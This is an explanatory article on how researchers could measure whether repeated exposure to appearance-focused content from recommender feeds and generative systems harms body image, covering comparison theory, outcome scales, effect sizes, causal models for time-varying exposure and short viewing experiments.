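# Measuring the cumulative effects of recommender and generative systems on body image

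## Body image, repeated exposure and the systems that supply it

Body image is how a person perceives, thinks about and feels about their own body. Psychologists studying media influence on body image began with magazines and television. Social media have since become a main source of pictures of admired bodies, and two kinds of software now supply them. Recommender systems choose and order what people see on services such as TikTok, Instagram and YouTube. Generative systems produce new text, images or video at a user's request. Either can show one person a great deal of appearance-focused content, meaning posts, videos or images that center on looks, weight, dieting or physique. Much of this content breaks no rule, and a single item may have no measurable effect. It remains an open question whether seeing many such items over time does harm, and how to find out.

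### Dissatisfaction, disordered eating and eating disorders

Body dissatisfaction, the outcome most studies measure, is the negative evaluation of one's own body. Women with a healthy body mass index can still dislike their weight and diet to reduce it, according to research cited by Blackburn and Hogg (2024) in *#ForYou?*. *Disentangling body image* distinguishes dissatisfaction from overvaluation, which is basing too much of one's self-worth on weight or shape, and from preoccupation, which is thinking about them excessively. Someone can dislike their stomach for years without either of these. Of the three, overvaluation is the one that appears among the diagnostic criteria for anorexia nervosa.

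Blackburn and Hogg describe body dissatisfaction as normal in Western societies, especially among adolescent women, but surveys do not always support this. In *Navigating Beauty Standards on Social Media*, Kvardova, Machackova and colleagues (2025) asked 2,500 Czech boys and girls aged 11 to 16 how satisfied they were with their figure, thighs, abdomen, hips and buttocks, and only 11% scored as rather or very dissatisfied. *What size and shape am I?* (2026) summarises research linking high dissatisfaction to anxiety, depression and lower life satisfaction, and to a greater risk that an eating disorder will begin, worsen or return.

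Disordered eating is a pattern of behavior that can include dieting, skipping meals, bingeing, misusing laxatives and exercising compulsively. According to Sharp (2025) in *What's the difference between an eating disorder and disordered eating?*, the term applies when these behaviors are not frequent or severe enough for a diagnosis. An eating disorder is a psychiatric illness that a clinician diagnoses after asking how often the behaviors occur and how much they disrupt daily life. *What Are Common Types of Eating Disorders?*, from the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), lists four common types. People with anorexia nervosa severely restrict food because of a distorted self-image or an intense fear of gaining weight. People with bulimia nervosa binge and then try to undo it, for instance by vomiting, while those with binge-eating disorder regularly lose control over their eating.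 People with avoidant/restrictive food intake disorder limit the amount and variety of food they eat.

Sharp reports that about 8.4% of women and 2.2% of men develop an eating disorder in their lifetime, and that 30% of girls and 17% of boys aged 6 to 18 report disordered eating, but warns that such estimates vary widely with the definition used. Disordered eating, especially dieting, usually precedes an eating disorder, yet many people who diet never develop one. An experiment in which images make people unhappier with their bodies for an afternoon therefore does not show that the same images cause anorexia. Much of the debate over social media is about how far evidence on milder outcomes, such as body dissatisfaction, supports conclusions about eating disorders.

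Orthorexia nervosa is a pathological concern with eating properly, in which a person rigidly avoids food they think is impure. No diagnostic manual lists it as a disorder. It is relevant here because videos about "clean eating" resemble health advice and often contain it.

### Comparison and internalization

The usual account of why other people's bodies affect how someone feels about their own goes back to the psychologist Leon Festinger. In *A Theory of Social Comparison Processes* (1954), he proposed that humans have a drive to evaluate their opinions and abilities, and that they compare themselves with other people when they lack an objective measure. Later researchers applied the idea to looks, for which objective measures are scarce. Judging one's own looks against someone else's is called appearance comparison.

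People can compare themselves upward, with someone who seems better off, or downward, with someone who seems worse off. Upward comparison can lead to assimilation, in which people feel closer to the person they admire and may feel inspired, or to contrast, in which they feel further away and worse. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Social Media Exposure to Upward Comparison* reports that Gerber and colleagues reviewed some sixty years of comparison studies and found that people mostly compare upward and that contrast is the usual reaction. Assimilation was weak and occurred only when experimenters specially prompted it.

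Social media probably make upward comparison more frequent, since people choose their best pictures and edit them before posting. The same article cites one study in which Facebook users made about three comparisons in 20 minutes and another, from 1992, in which people made roughly one a day in ordinary life. Different researchers made these counts decades apart, so the ratio between them is imprecise, but an increase is plausible.

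Festinger's theory doesn't explain where the standard comes from. The tripartite influence model, which Thompson and colleagues developed when the media still meant television and magazines, identifies three sources of pressure: media, peers and parents. *Body talk and the internalization of the ideal body image* gives the examples of relatives and friends who tease or comment on someone's weight, and media that show thin bodies and give advice on how to get one. These pressures affect body dissatisfaction through appearance comparison and through internalization, in which a person adopts an appearance ideal, typically thinness for girls and muscularity for boys, as a personal standard. Most people fall short of the ideal, which makes them dissatisfied. On social media the sources overlap, because a friend's edited photograph with admiring comments is both media and peer pressure.

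Researchers disagree about the order of the two routes, comparison and internalization. Thompson and colleagues proposed that they operate in parallel. Kvardova and colleagues cite a later study of early adolescent girls in which internalization came first: girls who had adopted the media ideal went on to compare themselves more, and this comparison predicted later dissatisfaction. Repeated comparison could also conceivably instil the ideal gradually, though Kvardova and colleagues knew of no study that supported this order. The order matters for slow harm because the effect of a comparison can fade within hours, whereas a personal standard, once adopted, stays with the person after they put the phone down. If repeated exposure does lasting damage, internalization is the more likely route. However, the model does not specify how many images this takes, or over how long.

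### How researchers measure the outcomes

Nearly all the evidence comes from asking people how they feel about their bodies, either at that moment (a state measure) or usually (a trait measure).

The simplest state measure is the visual analogue scale, a line on which the participant marks a point. In *Fitspiration, Thinspiration, Body Positivity, and Body Neutrality Contents on Image‐Based Social Media* (2026), women rated the statement "Right now, in this moment, I am dissatisfied with my body" from 0 (not at all) to 100 (extremely). Marking the line takes seconds, so researchers can use the scale many times a day, or just before and just after showing people pictures. *Impact on women's body satisfaction of exposure to postpartum imagery* (2025) used one line for weight and one for appearance, both before and after the pictures, and took the change in the average as its result. The method's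 obvious weakness is that people who rate their body, look at pictures of bodies and then rate their body again can guess what the study is about.

To measure longer-term body image, many researchers use the Body Esteem Scale for Adolescents and Adults, which has 23 items that people answer from "never" to "always". *Validation of a Latin-American Spanish version of the Body Esteem Scale* quotes one item from each of its three parts: "I like what I look like in pictures" for appearance, "I am satisfied with my weight" for weight, and "My looks help me to get dates" for the judgments people attribute to others. Scores on the scale are stable. *The validity and reliability of the Turkish version of the Body Esteem Scale* reports that when the scale's developers retested 97 Canadian college students after three months, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.83 to 0.92, where 1 would be perfect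 agreement. A shift on a trait scale like this is therefore better evidence of lasting change than a dip on a slider, but a study of a few weeks may end before any shift appears.

Measuring symptoms of eating disorders requires questions about how often they occur. On the *Eating Disorder Examination Questionnaire (EDE-Q 6.0)* by Fairburn and Beglin (2008), respondents report, for example, on how many of the past 28 days they have been "deliberately trying to limit the amount of food you eat" to influence their shape or weight. No days scores 0, one to five days scores 1, and so on up to 6 for every day; someone who had tried to limit their food on ten days would score 2. The four parts of the questionnaire cover restraint and concerns about eating, shape and weight, and the overall score is their average. *Testing the validity of online psychophysical measurement of body image perception*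 gives 4 as the clinical cut-off. A score above 4 is a reason for a proper assessment, not a diagnosis.

Studies often report the effect size d, which is the difference between two group means in standard deviations. The meta-analysis of upward comparison pooled experiments from 48 articles and found an effect of −0.31 on body image (in g, a close relative of d that corrects for small samples). Participants who saw people apparently better off than themselves ended up with a worse body image than those who saw something else. On the Czech questionnaire, where answers ran from 1 to 5 and the standard deviation was about 1, a gap of that size would be about 0.3 points. If one picked a person at random from each group, the one from the upward-comparison group would have the worse body image about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the pictures had no effect.

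By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Jacob Cohen, who proposed these labels, admitted that they were arbitrary. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, a 2013 primer, notes that an intervention that reliably reduced suicides with a d of only 0.1 would matter a great deal. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* (2025) adds that a small effect that occurs often might have more total impact than a large one that occurs rarely. A single d cannot show whether the effects of images on body image add up.

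The correlation r, which ranges from −1 to 1, measures how closely two quantities vary together across people. In the first wave of the Czech survey, people who compared their appearance with others' on social media more often tended to be more dissatisfied with their bodies (r = 0.34). Squaring r gives the share of variation the two measures have in common, here about 12%. Body dissatisfaction had almost no correlation with appearance activity, which covered both seeing and posting content about ideal bodies and how to get them (r = 0.02).

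*Social Comparison and Its Association With Disordered Eating Symptoms* (2026) combined 305 studies with 126,702 participants and found an association between the two equivalent to an r of about 0.41, which is sizeable by the standards of the field. This correlation cannot show whether comparison leads to symptoms, symptoms lead people to compare, or something else causes both. Most of the literature has the same limitation. *Social Media Use, Body Image, and Eating Disorder Symptoms* (Dubicka, Elvins and colleagues, 2026) covers 62 studies of young people, of which 45 measured everything at one point in time and five followed people over a longer period.

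### Two ways of supplying content

A recommender selects from items that already exist. When someone opens the app, the software narrows those items to a manageable set of candidates. A statistical model then predicts how long the user would watch each candidate and whether they would finish it, like it or share it. The software combines these predictions into a score and shows the highest-scoring items first, and the user's reactions become data for the next round. Watch time is a rich signal because people supply it without pressing anything. A user who watches a weight-loss video to the end and swipes away a cooking clip after two seconds has given the system two data points. Blackburn and Hogg describe TikTok's "For You" page in these terms, with likes, shares, comments and searches all bringing more similar content, including from creators the user has never followed.

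The model can do all of this without a concept of body image. It needs only a pattern in which people who watched one sort of video went on to watch another. A long watch time also doesn't show why someone kept watching, whether from enjoyment, worry or envy. Someone who already feels bad about their body may linger on diet videos for that reason. In that case, their feed is partly an effect of the dissatisfaction that researchers want to attribute to it.

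A generative system makes the item, and the user's request shapes it. A language model writes an answer a fragment at a time, computing what is likely to come next from the request and the text so far. An image model turns a description or an uploaded photograph into a new picture. People can therefore ask for exactly what they want, such as their own face with a narrower jaw or a week of meals to reach a target weight, whereas a feed has to predict it. Patterns from the training data fill in whatever the request leaves open, so a request for "a fit woman on a beach" produces a particular body that the user never specified. The user may be the only person who ever sees the picture, in which case nobody else can report it. Unlike in a feed, repetition depends on the user coming back with new requests and on whether the system carries earlier requests over into later answers. Feeds can also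 recommend generated videos like any others.

### Harm without a harmful item

Cumulative harm comes from repeated exposure to one kind of content, or to a combination of kinds, even if no single item causes it. For example, a fifteen-year-old who wants to get fitter for football might watch a workout video to the end. More workouts follow, then high-protein recipes, before-and-after pictures and videos of what athletic people eat in a day. *Navigating the Algorithm* (Socol, Andrei and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on adolescents and social media, describes this pattern, in which a teenager interested in diets and fitness keeps getting more of both. At twenty videos a day, the fifteen-year-old would see about 1,800 in three months. Each video would pass moderation, and some would give sound advice. By then, the fifteen-year-old might be skipping breakfast and checking the mirror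 between lessons.

No single video did that, and the 1,800 together may not have either. The teenager may already have been heading that way, with the recommendations reflecting existing interests. Another teenager with the same feed might only have got fitter. Blackburn and Hogg acknowledge that fitness content can encourage exercise and healthy eating, but they object that it typically shows only one type of body. In their study of 273 women aged 18 to 28, 43% said that fitness and sports videos came up frequently on their "For You" page, and 64% said they had seen disordered-eating content there. These figures rely on memory, and the researchers did not ask for details, so some of the disordered-eating videos may have been warnings or recovery stories.

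There is some evidence that effects can build up over a short span. The meta-analysis of upward comparison describes a study by Midgley and colleagues in which people browsed their own feeds and rated themselves after each post. The posts had immediate negative effects, which accumulated into lower self-esteem, mood and life satisfaction by the end of the session. The study covered a single session, and its outcomes were broader than body image. To track this over months, a researcher would need each person's exposure history (the full record of what they were shown and when) and repeated measures of how they felt.

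Most safety testing uses per-output evaluations, which judge each item or response separately, for instance by checking one video against a platform's rules or one chatbot answer against a list of criteria. All 1,800 of the teenager's videos could pass such a test, because the number and order of the videos one person has watched don't affect the result for any of them.

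## How small effects could add up, and what a study must estimate

### Comparing two exposure histories

To find out whether the 1,800 videos harmed the fifteen-year-old, a study would have to compare the teenager's body image after those three months with what it would have been after three months of a different feed, but it can observe only one of these outcomes.

Statisticians describe the comparison with potential outcomes, the results that would follow from each possible course of events, whether or not it occurs. Let e stand for an exposure history, here a list of how many appearance-focused videos a person sees on each of 90 days. Y(e) is the body satisfaction that person would have on day 91 under that history. The effect of history e compared with another history, e′, is then

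Y(e) − Y(e′)

For the fifteen-year-old, e might be twenty videos every day and e′ no videos. Since nobody lives through both, studies estimate the average difference across a group. That average can't show which members the videos harmed, or what share of the unhappy members are unhappy because of the videos (the attributable fraction).

An exposure that changes over time has no single causal effect, so a study must specify which two exposure histories it is comparing, as Hernán and Robins (2024) explain in their textbook *Causal Inference*. Even if each day's exposure could only be heavy or light, there would be 2^90 possible histories over 90 days, more than 10^27. A regulator might learn more from comparing twenty videos a day with five than from comparing twenty with none. A history can also follow a rule, such as showing fitness videos until the user's satisfaction drops. *Causal Inference*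 calls such a rule a dynamic strategy and gives the example of starting HIV treatment once a patient's count of CD4 immune cells is low. Recommender systems already follow dynamic strategies, because what they show depends on how the user has behaved.

The effect of one video is a separate quantity, defined by comparing two histories that differ only in that video. If the effects don't interact, the 1,800 single-video effects sum to the effect of the whole run. If they do interact, the sum can be badly wrong, because removing any one video might change nothing while removing all of them changes a lot.

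### Fading, lasting and other patterns

In the simplest case, each video slightly lowers body satisfaction and the effect then fades. Mood researchers measure this persistence as inertia, which *What's in a Day?* describes as the share of a feeling that carries over from one measurement to the next. If effects fade within hours, someone who watches the same amount every day is never much worse off than after the first day. But daily effects accumulate if they last longer, as they might when a person has adopted an ideal as a personal standard.

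Exposure might also have no effect until it passes a threshold. *Time Spent on Social Media and Risk of Depression in Adolescents*, a meta-analysis, found no sign of a threshold, as the risk of depression rose linearly with daily hours of use. But it covered depression and total time rather than body image and content, and if thresholds differed between teenagers, the average risk could still appear to rise linearly.

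People may also respond less as they see more. *Habituation to pain* quotes a standard definition of habituation as "a behavioral response decrement that results from repeated stimulation" and is not caused by tired senses or muscles. For example, the hundredth image of abdominal muscles may affect a viewer less than the first. Sensitization is the opposite, a response that grows with repetition. In a vision study, *Pattern-induced visual discomfort and its cumulative effects revealed by pupillary measures*, people rated unpleasant patterns as more uncomfortable the more often they saw them. The researchers suggest that this happens only when a pattern is unpleasant enough to begin with, though in one experiment the effect became clear only after they excluded the mildest patterns. Vision research can't settle whether people respond to repeated physique videos more as they do to striped patterns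 that hurt the eyes or as they do to commercials they stop noticing.

The best-known argument that small effects grow comes from baseball. In 1985 the psychologist Robert Abelson calculated that batting skill explained only about 0.3% of the variation in whether a player got a hit in a single turn at bat, although skill matters over a season. Over 1,000 turns, luck mostly cancels out and skill explains about 75% of the variation. Berggren and Flake (2026), in *Effects May Both Increase or Decrease in the Long Term*, object that Abelson was in effect predicting players' long-run hitting from their long-run hitting. Psychological outcomes, by contrast, usually have several lasting causes. If other stable causes account for just 5% of the remaining variation, the same 0.3% grows to only about 6% over 1,000 turns. The share can even shrink if much of the original effect came from passing states,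 such as a good or bad day.

Their calculation concerns how much of the difference between people an exposure explains. A feed that made everyone unhappier by the same small amount would do harm but explain none of that difference. So small effects could still accumulate, but the critique shows that we can't presume they do. Berggren and Flake conclude that researchers who claim a small effect will build up need to measure it over the long term, which seems right for body image too.

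### A model with invented numbers

A one-line model shows how much depends on persistence:

S(t) = r S(t−1) + b E(t)

S(t) is a person's body satisfaction on day t, in standard deviations above or below where it would be with no appearance-focused videos. E(t) is the number of such videos the person sees that day, and b is the effect of one video. The share of an effect that persists to the next day is r, which ranges from 0, where the effect is gone by the next day, to 1, where it never fades.

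Suppose that b = −0.002 and E = 30. These values are invented for illustration; no study has measured them. On the first day, satisfaction falls by only 30 × 0.002 = 0.06. If r = 0.5, half of that drop remains the next day and another 0.06 is added, for a total drop of 0.09. The decline slows as satisfaction approaches the level where each day's fading cancels the new effect. Setting S(t) equal to S(t−1) gives this level as bE/(1 − r), which is −0.06/0.5 = −0.12. If r = 0.95, the level is −0.06/0.05 = −1.2, ten times as large.

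| Share persisting to the next day | Day 1 | Day 7 | Day 30 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | −0.06 | −0.12 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| r = 0.95 | −0.06 | −0.36 | −0.94 | −1.2 |
| r = 1 | −0.06 | −0.42 | −1.8 | no limit |

The first column is the same in every row, so an experiment that measures people once, right after they watch, can't distinguish a feed whose effects level off at a trivial amount from one whose effects become severe.

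However, a long-run effect of −1.2 is implausibly large. It would leave the average viewer less satisfied than about 88% of people who saw no such videos. In the pooled experiments on upward comparison, the effect was −0.31 immediately after exposure, when an effect that fades should be near its strongest. If half of all teenagers watched 30 such videos a day and the other half watched none, a gap of 1.2 would account for about 26% of the variation in their body satisfaction. *Connected but at Risk*, a review, cites analyses in which use of digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the variation in adolescent well-being. It also cites a daily-diary study that logged social media time on people's devices and found no consistent link with body dissatisfaction. Time on a phone is a poor measure of exposure to videos about bodies, so these results don't exclude a larger effect of content,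 though one as large as −1.2 would be hard to miss.

Long-term data therefore constrain r and b together. For example, a good trial might rule out any long-run effect larger than 0.1 at 30 videos a day. If b were −0.002, r could then be no higher than 0.4. If r were 0.95, the effect of one video could be no larger than about 0.00017, a twelfth of the invented figure. To separate the two, researchers could measure how quickly the effect fades after people stop watching. Half of it would be gone in a day at r = 0.5, and in about two weeks at r = 0.95.

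The model is a simplification that treats all people and all videos alike and holds b constant. The value of b would have to shrink with exposure to represent habituation, grow to represent sensitization, and stay at zero up to some number of videos to represent a threshold.

### When the feed responds to the user

The model also assumes that the number of videos stays at 30 whatever happens to the viewer. That may not hold if dissatisfied viewers linger on diet videos. Suppose that each standard deviation of dissatisfaction brings 10 more videos the next day:

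E(t) = 30 − 10 S(t−1)

S is negative for a dissatisfied person, so the minus sign adds videos. With r = 0.95, substituting this into the model gives S(t) = 0.97 S(t−1) − 0.06. The long-run level falls from −1.2 to −0.06/0.03 = −2.0, and the daily total rises from 30 videos to 50. The loop in effect increases persistence, so it matters most when persistence is already high. With r = 0.5, it would lower the long-run level only from −0.12 to −0.125. If each standard deviation of dissatisfaction added 25 videos instead of 10, S would keep falling without leveling off at r = 0.95, though a real viewer's time is limited.

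Feedback loops can also reduce how much similar content a person sees. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) cites evidence that people quickly get bored with very similar recommendations. A teenager who tires of workout videos and swipes past them trains the system to recommend fewer.

In a published model, Chee, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, represent a user's tastes as a list of numbers, u, and each item as a similar list, v. On average, the tastes change after each choice like this:

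u(t+1) = β u₀ + α v(t) + (1 − α − β) u(t)

Here u₀ is the person's original taste, β is the strength of the pull back towards it, and α is the strength of the pull towards whatever they just watched. The main simulations used an α of 0.5 for harmless items and a β of 0.15. With these values, if someone kept choosing similar harmless items, their taste would settle at about 77% those items and 23% their original taste.

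The recommender in this model never suggests harmful items, but users find them on their own when they turn down its recommendations. If tastes never changed, the best policy would be to recommend whatever the user is most likely to click, however heavily the designers penalized harm, because every accepted recommendation keeps the user away from harmful items. If tastes do change, it matters which harmless items the system picks, since some draw people towards the harmful ones. In simulations with action films, where "harmful" meant a "severe" rating in IMDb's parental guide, users chose a harmful film 7.1% of the time under a policy that treated tastes as fixed and 5.5% of the time under one that allowed for changing tastes. They also clicked on slightly more recommendations under the second policy.

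Chee and colleagues took the films and initial tastes from real ratings but chose how fast tastes change themselves, so the percentages show what could happen and aren't estimates for any platform. Their model also requires a list of harmful items, which nobody could write for the fifteen-year-old's feed. Harm there would have to be measured by the viewer's state rather than the last thing they clicked.

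Pisani (2025), in *On the Longitudinal Impact of Exposure Bias in Recommender Systems*, points out that platforms periodically retrain their systems on behavior that earlier recommendations shaped, so any bias in what people see can intensify. Measuring this feedback loop requires long-term access to large numbers of users, which most researchers don't have, so many simulate it instead. According to *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024), Carroll and colleagues proposed learning from data how recommendations shift people's preferences and using those estimates to avoid undesirable shifts.

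### How many people a study needs

Suppose researchers randomly divide people into two equal groups, show the videos to one of them, and compare the averages. They usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect that really exists. With the conventional 5% significance test, the number of people needed in each group is about

n = 15.7/d²

The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance test and 0.84 from the 80%. Because d is squared, an effect half the size needs four times as many people. For the invented effects above, the numbers are:

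| Comparison with no videos | Effect size (d) | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| One video | 0.002 | 3.9 million |
| One day of 30 videos | 0.06 | 4,360 |
| Long run, r = 0.5 | 0.12 | 1,090 |
| Long run, r = 0.95 | 1.2 | about 12 |

No laboratory will recruit nearly eight million people to test one video, so an ordinary experiment that finds no effect of a single item provides almost no evidence about whether a series of such items does harm. The last row is another reason to doubt a long-run effect of 1.2, since even a very small trial would probably detect it if the trial lasted long enough.

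Measuring people beforehand lets researchers subtract much of the stable difference between them. If scores before and after correlate at 0.83, the lower of the retest figures for the Body Esteem Scale, the study needs only about 31% as many people. Detecting the effect of one day of videos then takes roughly 1,360 people per group, but detecting the effect of one video still takes 1.2 million. Dropout raises these numbers, particularly in studies that last for months.

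### When dissatisfaction is both cause and result

Random assignment keeps existing differences between people from determining what they see, but nobody is likely to assign teenagers their feeds for several years. Most long-term evidence comes from observing people whose feeds depend on what they do. This introduces time-varying confounding, the bias that arises when a person's changing condition affects both their later exposure and their later outcome.

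Suppose researchers record a teenager's feed in spring and autumn, and body dissatisfaction in summer and winter. A teenager who is dissatisfied in summer lingers on diet videos, so the autumn feed fills up with them. The same teenager is likely to be dissatisfied in winter whatever the autumn feed contains. If the researchers ignore the summer measurement, they will blame the autumn feed for dissatisfaction that was already there.

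The usual remedy is to adjust for the summer measurement, in effect comparing teenagers who were equally dissatisfied at that point. But the spring feed may have caused some of that dissatisfaction. The adjustment would then remove from the estimate any harm the spring feed did through summer dissatisfaction, which is part of what the researchers want to measure. *Making fair comparisons in pregnancy medication safety studies* describes the same "double bind" for antidepressants: earlier use influences how severe the depression is, and severity influences who takes them later in pregnancy.

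Adjustment can also create an association that would not otherwise exist. Suppose some teenagers have a relative who makes cruel remarks about their weight that the researchers never record. Among teenagers who were equally dissatisfied in summer, those with a heavy spring feed may be dissatisfied because of the feed, while those with a light one are more often dissatisfied because of the relative, who is still there in winter. The light-feed group then does worse, and the videos appear to protect people. *Causal Inference* shows that such adjustment can produce an apparent effect even when the true effect is zero. Panel models that separate within-person from between-person effects remove stable differences between teenagers, but don't by themselves remove this problem.

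*Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures* (Shinozaki and Suzuki, 2020) gives an invented example in which the true effect is known. Each of 15,000 people may be exposed in one, both or neither of two periods, and a condition measured between the periods affects who is exposed in the second. If nobody were ever exposed, 66% would have the outcome. If everybody were exposed both times, 48% would, so the exposure lowers the risk by 18 percentage points. A plain comparison makes the exposure look harmful, because 39% of the people who were never exposed have the outcome, compared with 51% of those exposed twice. Ordinary adjustment for the condition gives 59% for both groups, which makes the exposure appear to have no effect.

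### Weighting people instead of adjusting

Inverse-probability weighting recovers the right answer. It gives extra weight to people whose exposure was unusual given their intermediate condition, rather than holding that condition constant. In the weighted group, the condition no longer predicts exposure but still affects the outcome.

In Shinozaki and Suzuki's example, 630 people developed the condition but had no exposure in either period. The chance of going unexposed in the first period was 0.7. For those who then developed the condition, the chance of going unexposed in the second period was 0.1. Each of the 630 counts as 1/(0.7 × 0.1), or about 14.3 people, so together they count as 9,000. Another 3,360 people were never exposed and never developed the condition. Their chances of going unexposed were 0.7 and 0.8, so each counts as about 1.8 people and together they count as 6,000. Of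 the 15,000 people in this weighted population, 9,900 have the outcome, which gives the correct figure of 66%. The same procedure gives the correct 48% for people exposed both times.

Researchers usually stabilize the weights so that they vary less. For each period, they divide the probability of a person's actual exposure given past exposure alone by its probability given both past exposure and past condition. They multiply these ratios across periods to get the person's weight. Suppose half of all teenagers with the same feed history get a heavy feed this month, but 80% of the dissatisfied ones do. For this month, a dissatisfied teenager with a light feed gets a ratio of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and one with a heavy feed gets 0.5/0.8 = 0.625.

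A marginal structural model is the equation that researchers then fit to the weighted data. It expresses the average potential outcome as a function of exposure history. For feeds it might be

average Y(e) = β₀ + β₁ × (videos in the past week) + β₂ × (videos in earlier weeks)

β₂ will be close to zero if effects fade within days, but not if they last. The equation contains no term for the intermediate dissatisfaction because the weights already adjust for it. Robins, Hernan and Brumback (2000) introduced these models in *Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*.

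*Marginal Structural Models to Estimate the Causal Effect of Zidovudine* (2000), by the same three researchers, Hernán, Brumback and Robins, showed how much the method can matter with real patients. It followed 2,178 HIV-positive men, some of whom took the drug zidovudine. A low CD4 count made a man more likely both to start the drug and to die, and the drug in turn affected the count. Without adjustment, men on the drug died at 3.6 times the rate of the others. Adjusting for their condition at the start reduced this ratio to 2.3. With weights for their changing condition, the ratio was 0.7, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.6 to 1.0, so the drug now appeared to help. Similarly, a recommender that sends diet videos to people who are already unhappy could make the videos look more harmful than they are.

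The method depends on four assumptions, which *Long-term Exposure to Neighborhood Deprivation and Intimate Partner Violence Among Women* lists as exchangeability, consistency, positivity and correct models. Exchangeability means the researchers have measured everything that influences both exposure and later body image. An unrecorded breakup or hurtful comment can violate this assumption, and no test on the data can prove that it holds. *Quantifying Robustness to Unmeasured Confounding in Time-Varying Treatment Confounder Settings* (2026) extends a way of calculating how strong an unmeasured influence would have to be to explain away a result. Platforms have an advantage because they hold the signals their software used to choose the videos, but they don't know everything that made someone open the app.

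Consistency requires a clearly defined exposure. "Thirty appearance-focused videos" could mean thirty transformation stories or thirty lectures on protein. If these have different effects, the estimate applies to a particular mix of videos that may not exist on any other platform.

Positivity means that people have some chance of every level of exposure, whatever their circumstances. Personalization threatens this. If a system always sends diet videos to dissatisfied teenagers who search for diets, there are no similar teenagers who see few of these videos, and weighting cannot make up for their absence. Even when a few exist, their weights can become very large. Because weights are multiplied across periods, a teenager with a weight of 2.5 in each of twelve successive weeks would count as nearly 60,000 people. To reduce the resulting loss of precision, *Estimation of time-varying treatment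 effects using marginal structural models* (Seya, Taguri and Ishii, 2024) proposes weights for models that include only part of the exposure history, with a statistical test for how far back to go.

Finally, the equations for the weights and the outcome both have to be right. When Shinozaki and Suzuki deliberately used a slightly wrong equation for the weights, the estimated benefit shrank from 18 points to about 16. The error was mild, but they had only two periods and one intermediate condition.

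Researchers already use the method to study young people's mental health. *The impact of school absence on mental health* applied it to English children at ages 7, 11 and 14, and included earlier mental health problems in the weights. *Does later chronotype cause poorer adolescent mental health?* added weights for dropout, because teenagers with worse mental health are more likely to leave a study. To apply the method to feeds, researchers would need records of what each person saw and would need to measure body image often enough to have a measurement between successive changes in the feed.

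## Experiments with a single viewing session

Random assignment avoids the confounding that weighting tries to correct, and it is easy to arrange for a few minutes of viewing. In the usual experiment, participants rate how they feel about their bodies, view randomly assigned content, and repeat the rating. One group sees idealized bodies and another sees neutral content such as landscapes or animals. Some experiments add a group that sees body-positive content, which encourages people to accept bodies of all kinds. If satisfaction falls further in one group than in another, by more than chance would explain, the content caused the difference. That difference is an immediate reaction to one short exposure.

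### Eight minutes of TikTok

Blackburn and Hogg ran their experiment online in 2021, mostly with women living in Australia. Of the 273 women in the final sample, 126 watched a seven- to eight-minute compilation of pro-anorexia TikTok videos. The other 147 watched a compilation of nature, cooking, animal and comedy videos. About six minutes of the pro-anorexia compilation showed disordered eating, including young women starving themselves, joking about it and recommending ice cubes for hunger. Another minute was fitspiration (content meant to inspire people to get fit), with workouts for a smaller waist and juices for losing belly fat.

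Before and after the videos, the women used a nine-point scale to answer six questions about how they felt about their looks at that moment. They also completed a 22-item questionnaire on appearance ideals. Higher scores mean that a woman has internalized those ideals more or feels more pressure to look a certain way.

| Measure | Videos | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body satisfaction | Pro-anorexia | 4.10 | 3.66 | −0.44 |
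| Body satisfaction | Neutral | 4.39 | 4.22 | −0.17 |
| Appearance ideals | Pro-anorexia | 68.91 | 70.79 | +1.88 |
| Appearance ideals | Neutral | 67.18 | 66.80 | −0.38 |

Satisfaction fell by 0.27 points more in the pro-anorexia group, or about 0.16 standard deviations of the starting scores (p = 0.009). The choice of video accounted for about 3% of the variation in how much the women's scores changed (partial eta squared 0.03). The gap on the appearance-ideals questionnaire was also about 0.16 standard deviations (p = 0.005, partial eta squared 0.029). Blackburn and Hogg interpret this gap as increased internalization, but the questionnaire also covers pressure from family, peers and the media, and eight minutes is probably too short for anyone to adopt a lasting personal standard.

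Women who watched the neutral videos also became less satisfied, which Blackburn and Hogg had not expected. They offer two explanations. Answering the same questions twice may have made the women more critical of their looks, whatever they watched in between. Or the neutral videos may have lowered satisfaction themselves, since about two minutes of them showed legs, arms and hands. If the first explanation is right, 0.27 is a fair estimate of the effect of the pro-anorexia videos. If the second is right, the estimate is too low. Without a comparison group, Blackburn and Hogg would have attributed the whole drop of 0.44 to the pro-anorexia videos.

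Of the 838 women who agreed to take part, 555 didn't finish. Most of them left before the videos, during the first body-image questions or a questionnaire about healthy eating, so the videos can't be why they left. Blackburn and Hogg suspect that the questions upset them. If so, the results leave out many of the women who might have reacted most to the videos.

### Milder content

Most of the pro-anorexia compilation was material that TikTok tries to keep off its service. The question of cumulative harm mainly concerns permitted content, for which the results are less consistent.

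In "What I eat in a day" videos, creators show everything they eat, often alongside their figure. *Tick‐Tock, the Time Has Come*, a review of research on TikTok and eating disorders, describes two articles that tested such videos, by Davis and colleagues and by Strickland and colleagues. Both found harmful effects on symptoms, from more preoccupation with weight and shape to urges to vomit, which are more serious than lower body satisfaction.

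Pictures of food alone seem to have less effect. *A Review of Food-Related Social Media and Its Relationship to Body Image* describes an experiment by Kinkel-Ram and colleagues in which women in two American samples saw photographs of either low-calorie food or travel. The food photographs increased intentions to eat in disordered ways in one sample and affected body image in neither. *Association of Body Image, Body Weight and Social Media Use* summarises another experiment, in which 129 women spent five minutes on Instagram profiles about either clean eating or food in general. The women's average satisfaction did not change significantly, but it changed differently in the two groups, in a way that suggested clean-eating content might be harmful.

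The evidence on fitspiration conflicts. Blackburn and Hogg cite an experiment by Pryde and Prichard in which fitspiration videos on TikTok worsened young women's mood and made them compare themselves more, without making them less satisfied with their bodies. *Tick‐Tock, the Time Has Come* lists other experiments in which body satisfaction was lower after videos of fitspiration, workouts or thin dancers than after control videos.

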